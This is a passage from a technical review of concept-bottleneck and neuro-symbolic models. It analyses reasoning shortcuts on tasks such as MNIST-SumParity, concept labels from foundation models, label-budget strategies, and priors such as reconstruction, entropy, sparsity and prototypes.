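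Annotating more of the same images can't reduce this number. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that concept labels also provide rule examples without further annotation, because each image's concept labels can be paired with its training label. But these examples cover only the combinations that appear in the training images. Someone who knows the correct labels has to write examples for the other 25.

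Strongly correlated concepts cause a milder form of the problem. If nearly every bird with black wings in a collection also has a black tail, the inference layer can use either concept to recognise the species. Concept labels ensure that the model can tell wings from tails, but relying on the wrong one leads to errors on very few images.

### The experiment on biased parity data

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the bottleneck model on this biased data with and without each kind of supervision. Where they supplied concept labels, the model first learned only the concepts, then concepts and labels together. These are the F1 scores, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations where they are large:

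| Concept labels | Rule examples | Labels, seen pairs | Rules, seen pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rules, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 ± 0.27 |

Every unseen pair has the label 1, so an F1 score averaged over both labels would drop below 0.5 after a single mistake. The reported numbers don't show this drop, so they are probably accuracies.

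The four models predict labels about equally well on seen pairs, with the two trained without concept labels doing slightly better. On unseen pairs, only the model with both kinds of supervision does well.

The rise from 0.01 to 0.40 doesn't mean that concept labels taught the model part of the rule. With a parity extractor, every unseen pair depends on the same cell, and that cell is wrong. A digit reader uses 25 separate cells for the unseen pairs, and filling them by coin toss would give about 0.50.

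The rule scores in the second row may make the rule examples look ineffective only because of how the test is scored. The test uses the model's own names for the digits, and if the extractor uses only two values, the names of the other eight are arbitrary. A completely correct parity table would then score about 0.57, by a hand calculation that pairs those names at random, which is almost exactly what the model scored.

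It is unclear whether the rule examples included the 25 unseen pairs. One appendix of the paper defines rule examples only for combinations in the support, while another mentions 100 combinations to supervise. Neither reading fits all the results:

- If the examples included the unseen pairs, the model in the second row should have labelled those pairs correctly. Parity doesn't depend on order, so with the full parity table, a shared extractor that gives firm answers and gets (odd, even) pairs right must also get (even, odd) pairs right. The model scored 0.01.
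- If the examples left out the unseen pairs, they added almost nothing to the concept labels, because an annotated image of a 3 and an 8 already links those digits to the label "odd". Yet adding them raised the score from 0.40 to 0.97.

The last row is also odd. With full concept labels, the extractor should read nearly every digit correctly, so the label test and the rule test should use the same cells, but they give 0.97 and 0.69. One difference is that the rule test uses firm values, while real images produce probabilities. The model may depend on those exact probabilities, as it seems to have done on MNIST-Add without the entropy term. The large standard deviation also means the table was much better in some runs than in others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neither kind of supervision is enough alone, but it doesn't establish that a model with both has learned the parity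 rule.

The Clevr task has about 86 million combinations of objects, too many to cover with rule examples. Bortolotti and colleagues supplied at most 500 random examples and report that the learned rules didn't generalise beyond them.

### Concept labels from foundation models

Concept labels do more than the other kinds of data to determine the concepts, but they are expensive. Many recent designs therefore get them from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has already trained on very broad data. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with human annotations. They tested three models:

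- CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wings".
- Grounding DINO looks for the object that a phrase describes and draws a box around it.
- LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about an image, so one can ask it whether each concept is present.

The images came from Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts), CelebA (celebrity faces with 39) and CUB (the bird photographs with 112). All three models received the same concept descriptions. Precision measures how many of a model's labels agree with the human ones, and recall measures how many of the human labels it reproduces:

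| Model | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO would be a fair substitute for a human annotator on birds but a terrible one on simple coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models failed on the shapes because the synthetic images look unlike their training data. Someone without any human labels couldn't easily tell whether a model was a good substitute for an annotator on their own images.

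A model can predict labels accurately even when it has learned its concepts poorly. On Shapes3d, where the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object, a bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores reached a label F1 of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on human concept labels. But its concept score was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model. The paper describes this score as the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, so 0.31 would be worse than guessing. A later paper by the same group gives 0.72 for the same design and dataset, so the earlier figure probably measures something else, but the gap is large either way. Leakage helps explain the accurate predictions, because concepts with little true relation to the label were far more predictive of it in this model than they should have been. On a scale from 0 to 1, its leakage was 0.64, compared with 0.18 for the model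 trained on human labels.

Wrong concept labels can be worse than missing ones. Suppose a foundation model labels every purple object blue. The constraint on α then requires the extractor to merge the two colours, which rules out the intended concept map. Adding more such labels enforces the mistake more strictly. Random errors do less damage, because the correct value is still the most common label for each kind of image. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that labels from foundation models may cause joint shortcuts.

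These results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. CLIP dates from 2021. Debole and colleagues thought larger models might give better labels, but left them out because designers of concept-based models rarely use them due to their cost.

### Adding a few human labels

A foundation model can be more useful for judging which images are alike than for naming what they show. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, built a model on this idea:

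1. A foundation model turns every training image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
2. People annotate the concepts in a small number of images.
3. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the value in every other image from the annotated images with similar embeddings. Its uncertainty is high where there are few of them.
4. A linear inference layer learns to predict the task label from these concept predictions, using the whole training set.

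The researchers started with 40 annotated images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. That is 0.71% of the training images for Shapes3d, 1.4% for CelebA, 4.8% for a set of skin lesion photographs and 7.0% for CUB. They tried embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, a network trained on images alone. These are the F1 scores for the concepts:

| Concept supervision | Shapes3d | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
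|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model only, best of three designs | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 340 human-annotated images, ordinary bottleneck model | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 340 human-annotated images, CLIP embeddings | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 340 human-annotated images, DINOv3 embeddings | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| All images human-annotated, ordinary bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

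On Shapes3d, CLIP was nearly useless for annotating images, yet its embeddings and 340 annotated images gave a concept score of 0.91. The embeddings must therefore separate most of the colours and shapes, even though CLIP often mislabels them. With DINOv3 embeddings, the hybrid model matched or beat the bottleneck model trained on full annotations on birds and skin lesions. Part of that advantage may come from DINOv3's much broader training, because the ordinary bottleneck model doesn't use its embeddings.

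The Gaussian process isn't always necessary. With DINOv3 embeddings, a linear classifier trained on the same number of annotated images did at least as well on faces and skin lesions.

Neither paper by this group compares the learned rules with the true ones. The hybrid model's labels greatly improve the concepts, but they come from ordinary training images, so they leave the same gaps in the rule table as any other concept labels.

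### Choosing which labels to buy

With a limited budget, it matters which labels one buys. In one of their experiments on MNIST-SumParity, Bortolotti and colleagues added concept labels for two digits at a time, in the order 3, 4, 1, 0, 2, 8, 9, 5, 6, 7, and found that the scores improved as they added more. A hand calculation gives the number of ways in which a shared extractor can still merge digits at each stage, if all pairs occur in training. The last column labels the even digits first and then the odd ones:

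| Digits with labels | Order in the experiment | Even digits first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,703 | 2,703 |
| 2 | 2,703 | 1,923 |
| 4 | 1,368 | 259 |
| 6 | 184 | 51 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The parity task already prevents the model from merging an odd digit with an even one, so labelling 3 and 4 rules out nothing more. Labelling 0 and 2 prevents the model from merging them, which the task alone would allow. All ten digits eventually need labels, whatever the order, because the model can merge an unlabelled digit with any other digit of the same parity. These counts show which labels add no constraint, but not how often training would produce each merger.

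This kind of planning requires knowing the rule. People who don't know it can ask for labels where the model is most uncertain, as Debole and colleagues did in their 2026 study. For CelebA, each round drew 95 random images, and people annotated the 2,340 most uncertain of their 3,705 concept values. Fully annotating 60 images takes the same number of labels. The researchers present their method as an improvement over annotating 60 random images, but their final scores are mixed. With CLIP embeddings, the concept score was one to three points higher on all four datasets. With DINOv3, it was two to four points lower on three of them and the same on CUB.

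Using uncertainty to choose which images to label can also miss the errors that matter here. A parity extractor may assign the value 1 to a 7 with complete confidence, so images of a 7 would not be selected for labeling.

Takemura and colleagues have proved bounds on the number of labels needed when the rules are explicit and fixed. Each query asks for the correct value of one output. If there are r possible values and k unintended answers that satisfy the rules, finding the intended answer takes at least log_r(k + 1) queries, rounded up, and at most as many as there are outputs on which the valid answers disagree. In their puzzle with four outputs and the digits 0 to 3, eight answers are valid, so the bounds are two and four. Two queries are enough, because learning that the first output is 0 forces the last to be 3 and leaves only two valid answers, which differ in the second output. Asking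 about that output decides between them.

They also propose listing all valid answers and always asking about the output that takes the most different values among the answers still possible. This may not reduce the number of questions needed. On a small synthetic version of BDD-OIA, a related method that fixes one output at a time had to fix all 21 before only the intended answer was left.

These bounds don't apply when the rules are learned. Without fixed rules, all 24 ways of assigning the four digits to the outputs are valid. Three queries identify which one the model uses, since the last digit follows by elimination, but they don't test the contents of the rule table. The bounds also assume that every output has a different value, so they don't allow for merged concepts.

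The table benefits most from rule examples for combinations that are missing from the training data. The biased parity task has 25 such combinations, and a person could write examples for them in a few minutes. BDD-OIA has over two million combinations, so nobody could write examples for them all.

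## What structure and prior assumptions can replace labels

Researchers also try to exclude wrong solutions without annotating every example. They restrict what the model can compute, add penalties to its training, or build in general knowledge about concepts and rules.

Two-bit XOR shows what some of these assumptions can achieve at best. The hand counts below are for a learned rule table and training data with all four combinations in equal numbers. Except in the last row, the extractor sees both bits at once:

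| Assumption | What it requires | Fitting pairs | Joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 168 | 160 |
| Entropy maximisation | Each learned bit is 0 half the time | 40 | 32 |
| Reconstruction | No two combinations share an output | 24 | 16 |
| Separate processing | Each learned bit depends on one true bit | 8 | 0 |

Entropy maximisation allows an extractor that outputs (0,1) whenever the bits agree and (1,0) whenever they differ. Reconstruction rules out this extractor because it merges different inputs, but still allows one that replaces the first bit with the XOR of both. Processing the bits separately rules out both errors in this example, but is less effective in larger tasks.

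### Processing each object separately

A shared extractor rules out all mixing between objects, but it can still merge values that have the same effect on the label, such as 3 and 5 in MNIST-SumParity.

The model can also mix concepts within an object. An extractor that takes a whole Clevr object as input can permute its 96 possible descriptions in 96! (about 10¹⁵⁰) ways, and a learned table can undo any of them. Only 1,935,360 of these permutations merely rename or reorder the attributes. Using a separate network for each attribute wouldn't help, because every network would still receive the same pixels.

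The objects also have to be found first, which can require annotations. For Clevr, Bortolotti and colleagues fine-tuned an object detector on bounding boxes from some of the training images. They couldn't split up the concepts of BDD-OIA by object, because those concepts describe whole traffic scenes.

### Reconstructing the input

A reconstruction penalty adds a second network, the decoder, which is trained to redraw the image from the predicted concepts. If the extractor gives the same output for every odd digit, the decoder cannot determine whether to draw a 3 or a 5. Since handwriting varies, the extractor also passes the decoder unnamed style variables, which should describe features such as slant and thickness.

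If the concepts and the style variables stay separate, a perfect reconstruction requires

α(g) ≠ α(g′) for any two different combinations g and g′ in the support.

This condition rules out merging but still allows every one-to-one map. When the extractor is unrestricted, most of these maps are not renamings. Takemura and colleagues mention a 2026 system that uses its logic component to impose a similar one-to-one condition.

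With a shared extractor, however, a one-to-one map of the ten digits only renames them. Combining the two assumptions should therefore rule out joint shortcuts in MNIST-SumParity when all digit pairs occur in training. In the biased version, the model would still learn nothing about the 25 missing cells of its table.

Reconstruction may not prevent shortcuts if the model fails to separate concepts from style. For example, the style variables could record that a digit is a 5 while the concept records only that it is odd. The decoder could then still reconstruct the digit, so merging the odd digits into one concept would not increase the reconstruction error. Reconstruction is also harder for photographs. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, whom the model must isolate from the background before redrawing.

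### Spreading predictions over all values

Entropy maximisation is the extra term that the bottleneck model's training already included. For each concept, Bortolotti and colleagues average the predicted probabilities and compute

penalty = 1 − (entropy of the average prediction) / (largest possible entropy).

The entropy penalty takes little compute, and it helps when the labels are already informative. In MNIST-Add, the wrong solution that uses only the values 0 and 9 has an average prediction split evenly between them, which has only 30% of the largest possible entropy. The penalty therefore counts strongly against this solution, which is consistent with the bottleneck model learning much worse concepts on that task without the penalty.

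A model can satisfy the penalty on parity without learning the digits. Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 20% to each of the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for every even digit, and does the same with the odd values for every odd digit. If all digits are equally common, every value has the same average probability and the penalty is zero. Every pair of values with nonzero probability has the right parity, so a layer based on probabilistic logic predicts the label with certainty, even though the concepts contain no information beyond parity.

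Removing the entropy term on MNIST-SumParity lowered the concept score only from 0.09 to 0.08. The collapse score rose from 0.66 to 0.72, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Grouping variants of the same image

Contrastive learning trains a model to predict similar concepts for an image and an altered copy of it, and different concepts for the other images in the batch. Bortolotti and colleagues made the copies by cropping, resizing and blurring the training images and varying their colours.

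The method excludes extractors whose output changes when the image is blurred. It also discourages merging, because an extractor with only two values can't keep many images apart. But it treats two drawings of a 7 as different images, so it pushes them apart too. In a batch of 128 pairs of digits, many images have to share a value because there are only ten, and the objective doesn't require images that share a value to show the same digit. For example, one value could stand for "even and upright" and another for "even and slanted".

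The choice of alterations is an assumption about which features don't matter. Marconato and colleagues warn that rotating a digit can turn it into a different one. Changing the colours is harmless for handwritten digits, but colour is one of the four concepts in Clevr, so changing it there teaches the extractor to ignore a concept it should recognise.

### The mitigation experiment

Bortolotti and colleagues tested these penalties on the bottleneck model with a shared extractor. On MNIST-SumParity, they gradually increased the number of digits with concept labels and trained models with entropy maximisation, reconstruction, contrastive learning, or all three. They kept only models that predicted the labels as well as possible.

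Concept labels improved the concepts and the rules and reduced collapse. The penalties did not further improve the concepts or the rules, even when the researchers combined all three, but contrastive learning consistently reduced collapse, both alone and in the combination. The trends were similar on Clevr, where the researchers added labels for size, shape, material and colour in that order, but of the three penalties they report only contrastive learning there. The evidence against the other two therefore comes from only one task, which uses digits.

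A single wrong solution can satisfy all three penalties, which helps explain why they achieved so little together. Suppose the extractor sorts even digits into five groups by slant, does the same with odd digits, and stores the digit's identity in the style variables. It uses all ten values equally often, assigns an image and its blurred copy to the same value, and gives the decoder enough information to redraw the image. The model also predicts parity correctly. It has no collapse, but its concepts represent slant and parity instead of digits.

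Bortolotti and colleagues don't report what the style variables contained, so this remains a hypothesis. The reconstruction penalty, weighted at 0.01, may also have been too weak, and selecting models by label scores wouldn't have revealed this.

The results don't contradict the theory for reconstruction, which assumes that concepts and style are separate. Marconato and colleagues list reconstruction and separate processing as strategies that provably reduce the number of shortcuts when the rules are fixed. They know of no such guarantee for entropy maximisation or contrastive learning. They conclude that many of the benefits seen with fixed rules don't carry over to learned rules.

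### Rules that use few concepts

Another approach is to restrict the rules by using a sparse inference layer, which bases each prediction on only a few concepts. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that favoring sparse layers can disentangle the concepts if several tasks share one extractor and each task needs only some of the concepts.

Suppose an image has a size s and a brightness b, and one task is to predict s and another to predict b. If the extractor outputs s and b, each task needs one weight. Outputting s + b and s − b preserves the same information, but each task then needs two weights. A penalty on the number of weights therefore favours the unmixed concepts.

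With a single task, the same penalty can have the opposite effect. If the task is to predict s + b, the mixed extractor needs one weight and the unmixed one needs two. The same happens with two-bit XOR when the extractor is unrestricted. Bortolotti and colleagues expect a sparsity penalty to substantially increase collapse on BDD-OIA, but they didn't test this.

The 2022 paper reports disentangled concepts on regression tasks with computer-generated shapes, and leaves nonlinear inference layers to future work. A hand-made example suggests that the idea can also work for discrete concepts and learned tables. The example has three bits and three tasks. Task A's label determines g₁ and g₂, task B's determines g₂ and g₃, and task C's determines g₁ and g₃. If the extractor and the tables are unrestricted, all 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps of the eight bit combinations fit the labels.

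If each table can read only two of the three learned bits, the tables for tasks A and B must share one. That bit can depend only on g₂, because g₂ is the only true bit that affects both labels. The same argument for the other pairs of tasks isolates g₁ and g₃. Only 48 maps remain, all of them renamings or reorderings. This works because the tasks overlap in different ways, so someone has to find and label tasks that do.

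### Restricting the rule language

A person may know something about the form of a rule without knowing the rule itself. In the biased version of MNIST-SumParity, for example, they might know that the order of the digits doesn't matter, so the table must satisfy β(c₁, c₂) = β(c₂, c₁).

Training includes every pair with an odd digit first and an even digit second. Requiring the table to treat the reversed pairs the same way therefore corrects the labels for the missing pairs and rules out subtraction. For a model that reads every digit correctly, this restriction reduces the number of tables that fit from 2²⁵ to one. Even a model that extracts only parity will label every missing pair correctly if it gives firm answers.

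But the concepts don't improve. All 2,703 ways of merging the digits remain, because "the two parities differ" is also a symmetric rule. Restricting the language further, to rules that depend on the sum of the two concept values, doesn't help either, because a parity extractor produces the sums 0, 1 and 2, and the model can learn to label only the sum 1 as odd.

A language that lacks the operations a task needs is also risky, because the extractor may then have to do part of the reasoning, as it does when a linear layer has to learn XOR.

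### Preferring short rules

Instead of excluding rules, one can prefer the shortest rule that fits. This is the minimum description length principle. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) applies it to a system that explains observations with learned programs. After each step k of a program, the system reconstructs the observation and measures the error. It then chooses the program length that minimises

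λᵏ × (error after step k), with λ greater than 1.

For example, if λ is 1.1, a two-step program with an error of 0.10 scores 0.121, and a four-step program with an error of 0.09 scores 0.132. The system therefore chooses the shorter one. The paper assumes that the shortest program offers the most reusable building blocks.

This assumption fails on the biased parity data because subtracting the parities takes one operation and the intended program takes two. If both programs have the same small error, the formula selects subtraction.

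The extractor's complexity makes the preference even stronger. Here is a simple way to count the bits needed to describe a solution, with one bit for each table cell:

| Solution | Assigning the ten digits to values | Rule table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity extractor | 10 bits | 4 bits | 14 bits |
| Digit reader | 33 bits | 100 bits | 133 bits |

Under a prior that halves a solution's probability for every additional bit, the parity extractor would be about 10³⁶ times as probable as the digit reader. It would still be more probable if a short formula replaced the large table, because the digit reader needs 33 bits even without a rule.

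The 2026 system differs in what the model has to predict. A program that reconstructs a whole observation can't discard most of its content, whereas a parity label contains only one bit. More informative labels, such as the sums in MNIST-Add, can therefore reverse the preference.

A preference for short rules is also more useful once something else has fixed the concepts. Suppose concept labels have taught a model to read digits, but the training data still lack the (even, odd) pairs. In a language with addition, remainders and comparisons, the correct rule needs two operations. The wrong rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even" needs at least three if it has to take two remainders and compare them, so the preference favors the correct rule. If the language included tests for odd and even digits, the wrong rule could be as short as the correct one.

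### Soft statements about concepts

Prior knowledge can also describe which concepts occur together. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use an ontology, a formal list of statements such as "a red light and a green light are never both on". The statements are soft, so a combination that violates one becomes less likely but not impossible. With w(c) as the weight that the statements give to a combination c, the model's prediction is

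probability of label y = (sum of p(c)w(c) over all c with label y) / (sum of p(c)w(c) over all c),

where p(c) is the extractor's probability for c.

They tested this with fixed rules. In their version of MNIST-Add, the smaller digit always comes first, but the sum doesn't reveal the order, so a model can report the two digits the wrong way round. The researchers added knowledge in stages, and these are the average concept scores over ten runs:

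| Knowledge about the digits | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| Each image shows exactly one digit | 0.21 |
| The same, and each digit is either even or odd | 0.26 |
| The same, and the first digit is usually not larger than the second | 0.50 |
| Full concept labels | 0.99 |

The label scores were about 0.99 in every row. Only the statement about order helped much, because it resolves an ambiguity that the labels don't. When Song and Hoehndorf used the prior and the predicted sum to decode the extractor's output, the concept score rose to 0.92, so a large part of the correction happens after perception.

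On a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, the concept score was 0.33 without the statements, 0.36 with them, and 0.46 with full concept labels. The method also depends on the statements being right. When the researchers added a false statement that favoured a shortcut, the decoded concepts shifted towards the shortcut.

Soft statements don't reduce the number of perfect solutions. If the extractor is certain of a combination with the right label, both sums in the formula contain only that combination, so its weight cancels. The label then has probability 1, even if the combination violates every statement. As Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge, the prior can influence training only while the extractor is still unsure.

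The same cancellation would occur with a learned rule table. Statements that exclude combinations also do little to prevent collapse, because an extractor that never predicts a green light can't violate the statement that excludes red and green lights together.

A strict ordering constraint could achieve more. Suppose MNIST-SumParity contained every pair whose first digit is no larger than its second, and training required a shared extractor to preserve that order. The extractor could then never give a larger digit a smaller output, and the labels would prevent it from giving neighbouring digits the same output, because their parities differ. The ten outputs would have to increase strictly from 0 to 9, so the extractor would read every digit correctly, even with a learned table. But the table's 45 cells for pairs with the larger digit first would get no training examples, so their contents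 would remain arbitrary.

### One labelled example for each concept value

Prototypes combine a few labels with an assumption about appearance. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) use one labelled image for each concept value, along with altered copies of it. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the prototype is the average of the lists for the labelled image and its copies. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the more probable the prototype's concept value is for that image.

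The method also stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For each training example, it selects those that match the label, weights them by how well they fit the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted result. The rules are fixed in all three experiments.

In one experiment, the training data contain only pairs of digits with the same parity, labelled with their sums, and the test pairs have one even and one odd digit. The new prototype method classified 96.4% of the test digits correctly, compared with 27.3% for an earlier method that searched for valid combinations without prototypes. An older prototype method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia reached 85.4%, but its results varied much more between runs. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, both prototype methods classified about 99% of the digits correctly, compared with 32% for the search without prototypes.

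In Galván-López and colleagues' test on the Sudoku boards, removing the prototype anchor lowered digit accuracy from 98.6% to 90.0%, whereas storing only one candidate combination for each board lowered it to 73.0%. These results don't quite support their claim that the labelled examples are the most important component.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labelled example for each concept value can exclude as many deterministic shortcuts as full concept labels. According to Marconato and colleagues, this requires the concept values to form separate clusters in the network's representation. Concepts without a distinctive appearance may not form such clusters.

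Much of this should also apply to learned rules, because prototypes constrain the extractor directly. If the clusters are separate, a shared extractor can learn to distinguish and name the digits from ten labelled images. If the training data also include every digit pair, the labels on those pairs determine the rule table.

The models in that experiment could add pairs absent from training, such as 3 and 8, because a person had supplied the rule for addition. A model that had to learn the rule as a table would have no training examples for the 50 cells that combine an even and an odd digit. It could fill them correctly only if its rule language, or some other assumption about the rules, connected them to cells that did have examples.
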